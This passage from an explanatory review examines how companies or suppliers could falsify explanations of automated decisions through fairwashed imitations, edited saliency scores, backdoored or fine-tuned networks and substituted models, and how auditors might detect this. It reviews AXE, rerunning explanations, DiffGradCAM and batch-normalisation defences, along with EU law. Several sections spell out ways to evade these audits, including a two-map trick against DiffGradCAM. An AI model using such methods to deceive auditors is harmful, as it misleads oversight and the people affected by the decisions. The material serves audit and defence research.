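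Omitting a single word can also have little effect on the average distance. If "he" makes up one in every 100 words of the job applications and every other word has the 0.01 gap of an honest explanation, omitting "he" raises the overall distance from 0.01 to 0.0115. Schneider and colleagues hid words that accounted for a set share of all relevance, so the words they omitted were not necessarily this rare. An auditor who suspects gender discrimination could calculate the distance for "he" and "she" alone, where the omission would raise it from 0.01 to 0.16, but they would have to know which words to check.

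### How often honest systems would fail

The published formula for the last step of both tests appears to contain an error. To decide whether one system is unusual, the auditor needs the standard deviation, which measures how far a single honest system typically lies from the average. The formula instead divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of stand-ins. The result measures how precisely the auditor knows the average, and with 35 stand-ins it is about six times too small.

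If an honest suspect comes from the same bell curve as the stand-ins and the auditor raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05, the published formula would flag about 78% of honest systems. Even with the correct standard deviation, the test would flag 10% instead of 5%, because it flags deviations in both directions but calculates the probability of only one.

The mistake may be only in the printed formula. If the software had used the same formula, most systems would have looked suspicious even without deception, which fits poorly with the finding that weak deception went undetected. But Schneider and colleagues do not state a false alarm rate for either test, so their results can't confirm this.

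ConsistencyChecker has a smaller bias as well. The test measures each model's distance from an average that includes the stand-ins but not the suspect, so each stand-in pulls the average slightly towards itself. If honest scores vary equally and independently across all models, an honest suspect's expected distance is 36/34 of a stand-in's, or about 6% larger. An auditor can remove this bias by leaving each stand-in out of the average when measuring its distance.

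An auditor could easily measure the false alarm rate by training more honest networks, treating each one as the suspect, and counting the alarms. Ranking the distances would also avoid the need to assume a bell curve. If the suspect is honest and interchangeable with the 35 stand-ins, and the auditor measures all 36 distances the same way, the chance that the suspect has the largest is 1 in 36, or about 3%. However, a real company's model is unlikely to be interchangeable with the auditor's stand-ins, since it learned from different data and probably has a different design.

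### AXE and the most important features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, also judge explanations by whether they help predict the decision, but without training copies of the suspect model. Their method, AXE, works on tables of data, such as loan records with one row per customer. It checks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to recover the model's decision:

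1. Take the most important feature, or the first few, from the explanation of one customer's decision.
2. Find the k customers whose records are most similar in those features, ignoring everything else.
3. Predict the customer's decision from the decisions those k customers received.
4. Repeat this for every customer and calculate the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a bank grants loans to all men and refuses all women. If the explanation of a woman's refusal names gender, her five nearest neighbours are all women. The bank refused all five, so the predicted decision is a refusal, which is correct. If the explanation names income instead, the five customers with the most similar incomes might be three men and two women. Most of them got a loan, so the predicted decision is a loan, which is wrong.

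Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on the disguised models that Slack and colleagues designed to fool LIME and SHAP. Those models behave differently when they receive artificial records. AXE uses only real records and the models' decisions on them, so the disguise does not affect it.

The test covered ten disguised models, which all relied on race or gender. Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand that each named a single feature as important. Some named the forbidden feature and were therefore correct. Others named one of the harmless features that the disguise was meant to promote, or some other feature. AXE gave these average scores, where 1 means that the neighbours predicted every decision correctly:

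| Data | Disguised models | Forbidden feature | Harmless feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 0.990–1.000 | 0.680–0.690 | 0.617–0.622 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 0.956–0.992 | 0.731–0.761 | 0.527–0.534 |
| Communities and Crime | 4 | 0.955–1.000 | 0.755–0.765 | 0.781–0.793 |

The correct explanations scored highest for all ten models. Two older measures did much worse. The first, which changes the features listed as important in an explanation and measures how much the output moves, failed for three models. The second, which changes the features listed as unimportant, failed for seven. Both measures use altered records, much as LIME and SHAP do, so a model built to fool those methods can fool the measures too.

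*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), a shorter paper by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, describes this as a "100% success rate". It reprints the same ten comparisons, so it adds no new evidence about detection.

### What the perfect score covers

The 100% refers to ten comparisons of averages. In each one, Rawal and colleagues already knew which explanations were correct and checked that AXE scored them higher. They didn't set a score below which an auditor should call an explanation false, and they didn't report how often AXE would wrongly flag an honest one.

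Genuine explanations can score very low. Rawal and colleagues used four standard, unaltered methods to explain one prediction from a diabetes model. SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. The plain gradients score is below the average for false explanations in all ten comparisons. A score for one prediction varies more than an average over many, but an auditor who has only one explanation could not treat a low score as evidence of falsification.

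An auditor with many records could instead score every feature and check whether any predicts the decisions much better than the one the company named. This would work very well for these disguised models, because race or gender alone predicted at least 95% of their decisions and no other feature came close. However, the reproduced models may have been unusually easy to detect. In the original experiment, the model disguised against SHAP on the Communities and Crime data decided differently from the underlying biased model in a quarter of cases. In the AXE experiment, race alone predicted 98.5% of the corresponding model's decisions, so the reproduced model seems to have followed race more strictly.

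Real models usually combine many features, which often correlate. AXE measures whether a feature predicts a decision, which doesn't prove that the model used it. Suppose an honest bank decides by occupation, and occupation reveals a customer's gender 95% of the time. Gender could then predict the bank's decisions almost as well as occupation does, even though the model never uses it. Conversely, a bank that decides by gender could name occupation in its explanations and score about 0.95, almost the same as the lowest score for a correct explanation in the table.

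The published AXE algorithm also doesn't exclude customers from their own nearest neighbours. With k = 1, a customer with a unique income would be their own nearest neighbour, and the prediction would always be correct. Leaving the customer out when applying AXE avoids this.

Rawal and colleagues limited AXE to tabular data. The procedure doesn't transfer easily to saliency maps, because the same pixel can belong to a dog's ear in one photograph and to the sky in another. Two photographs that match in their most important pixels may therefore have nothing else in common.

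### Agreement with the model as a warning sign

AXE detected explanations that named features with little connection to the decisions. A more careful deceiver would look for a false explanation that also predicts the decisions well, such as the fair-looking imitations that LaundryML finds.

A drop in agreement with the model does not reliably reveal a fairwashed imitation. In their 2021 experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues found high agreement even for people outside the group the imitation was built for. Fairwashed imitations also agreed with the model only slightly less often than imitations built without a fairness requirement.

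Aïvodji and colleagues also tested whether updating the model would expose the deception. A company that replaces its model but keeps the old explanation might find that the two no longer match. To simulate this, they built a fairwashed imitation of one model and compared it with three models of other kinds. In one case on the census data, the imitation matched 95% of the decisions of the neural network it was built for, and 93% to 95% of those of the other three. The match wasn't this close for every combination of model and fairness limit, but it was close often enough that checking for a drop in agreement after an update would miss many fairwashed explanations.

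These results don't contradict the AXE experiment, because the deceivers had different aims. Slack and colleagues built their models to fool LIME and SHAP, and nobody chose the harmless features for how well they predicted decisions. By contrast, Lakkaraju and Bastani's summaries for the law students hid race and gender but still matched almost all of the model's decisions. Rawal and colleagues did not test AXE against explanations of this kind.

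Since agreement alone is a poor warning sign, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how easily a company could deceive. An auditor can search all simple imitations that match, for example, at least 95% of the model's decisions, and find the fairest and the least fair among them. If an unfair model has such an imitation that looks fair, the company could use it for fairwashing. The range between the fairest and the least fair was wider on the census data than on criminal records, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on the census data. An auditor can use this calculation to identify which explanations deserve suspicion, but an honest company with the same model would get the same result.

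An auditor can learn more from agreement by comparing it between groups, as Shamsabadi and colleagues do with FRAUD-Detect. But Hinns and colleagues point out that some difference between groups is inevitable whenever the imitation is imperfect. To find out how large a difference is normal, an auditor could train many honest imitations on the company's reported decisions and measure the difference in each.

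## Tests that require access to the model

An auditor who can run the suspect model can enter the customer's data, apply the agreed explanation method to the model's decision, and compare the decision and explanation with those the customer received. The auditor then doesn't need stand-ins to estimate what an honest explanation would look like. Schneider and colleagues say that detection would be easy with this access, and they designed their statistical tests for auditors who lack it.

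### Rerunning the explanation

In the job application example, the company reported a score of 0 for the word "he". Grad-CAM on the real model gives 0.3, so a single explanation is enough to show that someone changed the score. Weak noise is just as easy to detect, because noise of strength 0.1 changes each score by 5% on average, while results from two computers differ at most in the last few digits.

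Explanations from methods that involve chance are harder to reproduce. LIME chooses its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs can differ even if neither was falsified. To reproduce the company's explanation, the auditor needs the random seed that the company used.

Because genuine explanations almost always match, this test can also detect rare falsifications, such as those of an employee who alters three decisions a year. Piland and colleagues generated a Grad-CAM map in about 52 milliseconds on one graphics card. At that speed, an auditor could rerun 100,000 explanations in about an hour and a half.

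The auditor has to rerun the decision as well as the explanation:

| Falsification | Rerun decision | Rerun explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the scores | Matches | Differs |
| Someone reports another decision, with the genuine map for it | Differs | Matches |
| The company picks a convenient honest explanation | Matches | Matches |
| Someone alters the image before it reaches the network | Matches | Matches |
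| The supplier trains the network to produce false maps | Matches | Matches |

Rerunning the method doesn't expose a convenient choice, an altered image or a tampered network, because in each case the customer received the output of the agreed method. An auditor could catch an altered image by getting the original photograph from the person who took it. A tampered network is harder to catch because the auditor rarely has an untampered version for comparison.

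### Whether the auditor has the right model

A company could also make its decisions with one model, edit the explanations, and give the auditor a second model whose real explanations match the edited ones. Schneider and colleagues recommend that auditors get access to the actual model, but they don't explain how an auditor could confirm that a model is the one the company uses.

An auditor can run past cases through the supplied model and compare the results with the decisions customers received. This exposes a substitute that decides differently, but the company can build one that makes the same decisions. In the earlier example of the bank that discriminated against women, adding a thousand times (0.4 × income − taxes) to the formula made gender look unimportant and left every real applicant's score unchanged. If the bank used the original formula and showed the auditor the altered one,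 all past decisions would match.

The auditor could expose this substitution by secretly sending an unusual application to the live system. Suppose a woman's income is 1 and her taxes are 0.39 instead of 0.4. The original formula doesn't include taxes and still gives her −0.8, while the altered one gives her 9.2. This works only if the bank doesn't recognise the application as a test.

A regulator could also require companies to register a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A matching fingerprint would prove that the auditor has the registered file, but not that this file made the decisions.

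### Averaging several explanation methods

An auditor with access to the model can run several explanation methods and average their maps. Suppose three methods each assign 80% of the relevance to a dog and 20% to the background. If an attacker changes one map to assign only 10% to the dog, the average still assigns 57% to it. The attacker has to change at least two of the maps to give the background more relevance than the dog. Rieger and Hansen's experiment with altered images, described earlier, supports this, even for an attacker who knows which methods the auditor averages.

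There is less reason to expect averaging to work against a tampered network. A supplier can include all three methods in the training penalty, and sometimes doesn't need to. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning against LRP often changed the Grad-CAM maps too.

Averaging makes manipulation harder but doesn't detect it. An auditor might treat disagreement between the methods as a warning sign, but they often disagree even when no one has manipulated the explanations.

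### Discarding the settings that hold a backdoor

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) propose a defence against the backdoors of Noppel and colleagues in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*. It targets batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each feature map:

output = γ × (value − stored mean) / stored spread + β

The network learns γ and β during training and stores a running mean and spread. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 backdoored networks with their originals and concluded that these layers can host part of the backdoor. Their defence replaces the step with

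output = (value − current mean) / current spread

The current mean and spread come from the images the network is processing, so nothing the attacker stored in this step remains. The defence needs no retraining.

Kadir and colleagues tested it on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs, using three explanation methods. The table shows the Grad-CAM results for photographs that contained the trigger. The explanation error is the average squared difference between an image's explanation map and the original network's map, and attack success is the share of images that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

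| What the trigger changes | Error before | Error after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the map | 0.33 | 0.05 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| The map and the decision | 0.35 | 0.04 | 100% | 1% |
| Only the decision | 0.02 | 0.03 | 100% | 0% |

After the defence, the networks classified 83% to 85% of these images correctly. The paper's abstract reports a 91% reduction in explanation error across the three attacks, but that figure can't apply to the backdoor that changes only the decision. Its maps were already close to the originals, and their error rose slightly after the defence.

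The defence worked less well with plain gradients. On traffic signs, the backdoor that changes only the decision still succeeded on 57% of images. With the backdoor that changes only the map, the defence cut accuracy on images with the trigger from 80% to 10%.

Kadir and colleagues also tried the smoothed activation function that Dombrowski and colleagues had recommended as a defense against altered images. It didn't stop the backdoors. With Grad-CAM, both backdoors that change the decision still succeeded every time.

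The defence works best when the network processes more than five images at once, although the error was also low with a single image. The mean and spread come from the whole group, so a patient's heatmap could depend slightly on which other patients' scans the hospital processes at the same time.

An attacker who knows about the defence might leave the batch normalisation settings alone and hide the backdoor in the other weights. When Kadir and colleagues tried this, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 91.3% to 11.5%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. They also tried fine-tuning with the replacement step in place, and accuracy fell to 12.5%. A client would notice either drop immediately. But developers often fine-tune networks successfully while keeping batch normalisation fixed, so a more careful attacker might do better.

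A supplier can get around the defence more easily by using a network without batch normalisation, because the defence then has nothing to replace. Backdoors in such networks changed the decision in 100% of cases. Kadir and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The defence disables a backdoor without showing the auditor that one existed. An auditor could turn it into a detector by running each image with and without the replacement and looking for decisions that change. Kadir and colleagues didn't measure how often this would raise a false alarm. They also tested only backdoors, so the results don't show whether the defence would help against a network that gives false maps for every image.

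### Explaining a contrast between classes

Piland and colleagues designed DiffGradCAM to resist networks trained to produce false maps. It uses a property of softmax, the formula that turns class scores into probabilities. For two classes with scores y₁ and y₂, the probability of the first is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y₁ − y₂)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10,000 to both changes neither the probability nor the decision. But Grad-CAM explains y₁ alone, so it highlights anything that raises y₁, even if it raises y₂ just as much. DiffGradCAM instead explains

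Δ = score of the chosen class − average score of the other classes

and otherwise uses the same formula as Grad-CAM.

In the toy network that decides between "grant" and "refuse", suppose a manipulator adds a third feature map with 1,000 in the bottom left corner and gives it the same weight for both classes:

| Feature map | Weight for "grant", used by Grad-CAM | Weight for "refuse" | Difference, used by DiffGradCAM |
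|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | -0.5 | 1 |
| Second | -0.25 | 0.25 | -0.5 |
| Added by the manipulator | 10 | 10 | 0 |

As in the earlier example, the added map hides everything else in the Grad-CAM heatmap, but it has no effect on DiffGradCAM's. DiffGradCAM also doubles the two original weights, which makes no visible difference once software rescales the heatmap.

Piland and colleagues first checked that DiffGradCAM agrees with Grad-CAM on networks that had not been manipulated. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and four networks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The average squared difference between the two methods was below 0.001 on every network. Versions of DiffGradCAM that contrast the chosen class with its highest-scoring alternative, or give more weight to high-scoring alternatives, differed much more from Grad-CAM on most networks.

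They then fine-tuned the networks on their hoax map, which highlights the edges of the image, and measured how much each method's maps changed. Lower numbers mean more resistance. Grad-CAM++ is an older variant that gives each location in a feature map its own weight, and DiffGradCAM++ combines Grad-CAM++ with the contrast.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
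| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

DiffGradCAM changed much less than Grad-CAM on three networks but slightly more on ConvNeXt. The abstract's claim that the new methods are "not susceptible to passive fooling" is too strong. Grad-CAM++ resisted the manipulation about as well as DiffGradCAM on the first three networks without using any contrast, and adding the contrast to it made little difference. So the contrast is one way to resist this manipulation, but an auditor could have got most of the benefit from Grad-CAM++, which already existed.

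Piland and colleagues present DiffGradCAM as a more robust explanation, but their figures suggest that it could also help detect tampering. On an honest network, Grad-CAM and DiffGradCAM maps are almost identical, so if fine-tuning changes one much more than the other, the two must then differ. From the reported averages, I calculate that the two maps differed by at least 0.04 on the tampered ResNet, more than 40 times as much as on the honest network. The minimum difference is about 0.07 for Inception and 0.005 for DenseNet. For ConvNeXt, the figures don't imply any difference.

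An auditor could therefore run both methods and treat a large difference as a warning sign, at least against a manipulator who hadn't prepared for it. Piland and colleagues didn't test a manipulator who trains the network against DiffGradCAM itself.

In the toy network, such a manipulator would succeed by adding two maps instead of one. The first has 1,000 in the bottom left and a weight of 10 for "grant" and 0 for "refuse". The second has 1,000 in the bottom right, with a weight of 0 for "grant" and 10 for "refuse". Subtracting 10,000 from each class score restores the original decisions. DiffGradCAM then highlights the bottom left for every "grant" and the bottom right for every "refuse".

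### Training a network to have steadier maps

An honest supplier can train a network to make its maps harder for outsiders to manipulate by altering images. The usual technique is adversarial training. At each step, the software looks for a small change to the training image that makes the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training can make explanations less stable in one respect. On 1,000 test images from each of three datasets, it improved input-side stability but worsened output-side stability. Input-side stability measures how little an image's map changes when random noise is added to the image. Output-side stability compares how much the map changes with how much the class scores change, so a network does badly if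 its map changes a lot while its scores hardly move.

To reduce the problem, Bhusal and colleagues blur the feature maps near the start of the network during adversarial training and add the blurred version to the original. These are the results for plain gradient maps, where a lower output-side score means a more stable map:

| Data | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
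|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | Output-side score | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Output-side score | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Output-side score | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Blurring recovered most of the lost stability on two datasets and almost none on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks still had the best output-side scores and were 10 to 30 percentage points more accurate, an advantage few hospitals would give up for more stable heatmaps.

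The output-side scores could have worsened without the maps moving more, because they divide the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Suppose noise changes a map by 10 units and the class scores by 5, which gives a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6 and 2, the ratio rises to 3 even though the map has become steadier. The improvement in input-side stability suggests that something like this may have happened. The ratio still matters for falsification, because an attacker has to change the map without changing the decision.

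Bhusal and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that smoother networks have steadier maps. For a network with a single layer, they prove that

change in the gradient map ≤ c × ‖w‖² × change in the image

where w is the list of weights and c is the greatest curvature of the activation function. But the gradient map of such a network is always w multiplied by a single number. The whole map can become stronger or weaker, or reverse its signs, but the relevance can't move from a dog to a cloud. The proof therefore says little about the attacks that move a heatmap to another part of the image.

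In one study, 65 graduate students who had worked in computer vision gave the blurred networks' maps the highest ratings. Their average trust in the classification, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring as well. The students put more trust in the networks that were about 10 points less accurate on these datasets, another sign that a clean-looking map can raise trust for the wrong reasons.

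Bhusal and colleagues used random noise and didn't test deliberate attempts to falsify the map, whether or not the attacker knew about the training. They also didn't test Grad-CAM. At best, this kind of training makes altered images less effective. It can't detect them, and it doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, who controls the training.

### What the law lets people demand

All these tests and defences require access to the model, which companies usually keep secret. European law gives many people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but that is different from a right to run the model and check the explanation.

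In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute between Dun & Bradstreet and an Austrian phone customer over a contract that cost €10 a month. It held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

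The words "actually applied" seem to rule out falsified explanations, because a company that deletes gender from its reasons has not described the procedure it applied. But the customer still has to find out about the deletion. The Court also suggested that a company could tell customers how different data would have changed the result. A company can choose a convenient counterfactual explanation of this kind without stating anything false.

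The EU's AI Act contains a second right. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They must ask whoever used the system, such as the bank, not the company that built it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR may take precedence in a credit case. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

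Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets that as the general date and doesn't list Article 86 as an exception. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk are also postponed to December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

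Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that guarantee auditors access to the actual model. They note that access to the training or test data would also help, because an auditor could compare the reported decisions with the decisions expected from the data.

The main objection to giving others access to a model is that it is a trade secret, and anyone who has its weights can copy it. This is a strong argument against giving the model to every customer, but a much weaker one against giving it to an auditor bound to secrecy. In GDPR cases, an authority or court already reviews such secrets and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. However, this procedure covers the information the customer asked for, so it doesn't automatically give an auditor a model to run.

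A company could let the auditor run the tests on the company's own computers, which would keep the weights secret. But the company would then control which model the auditor sees.
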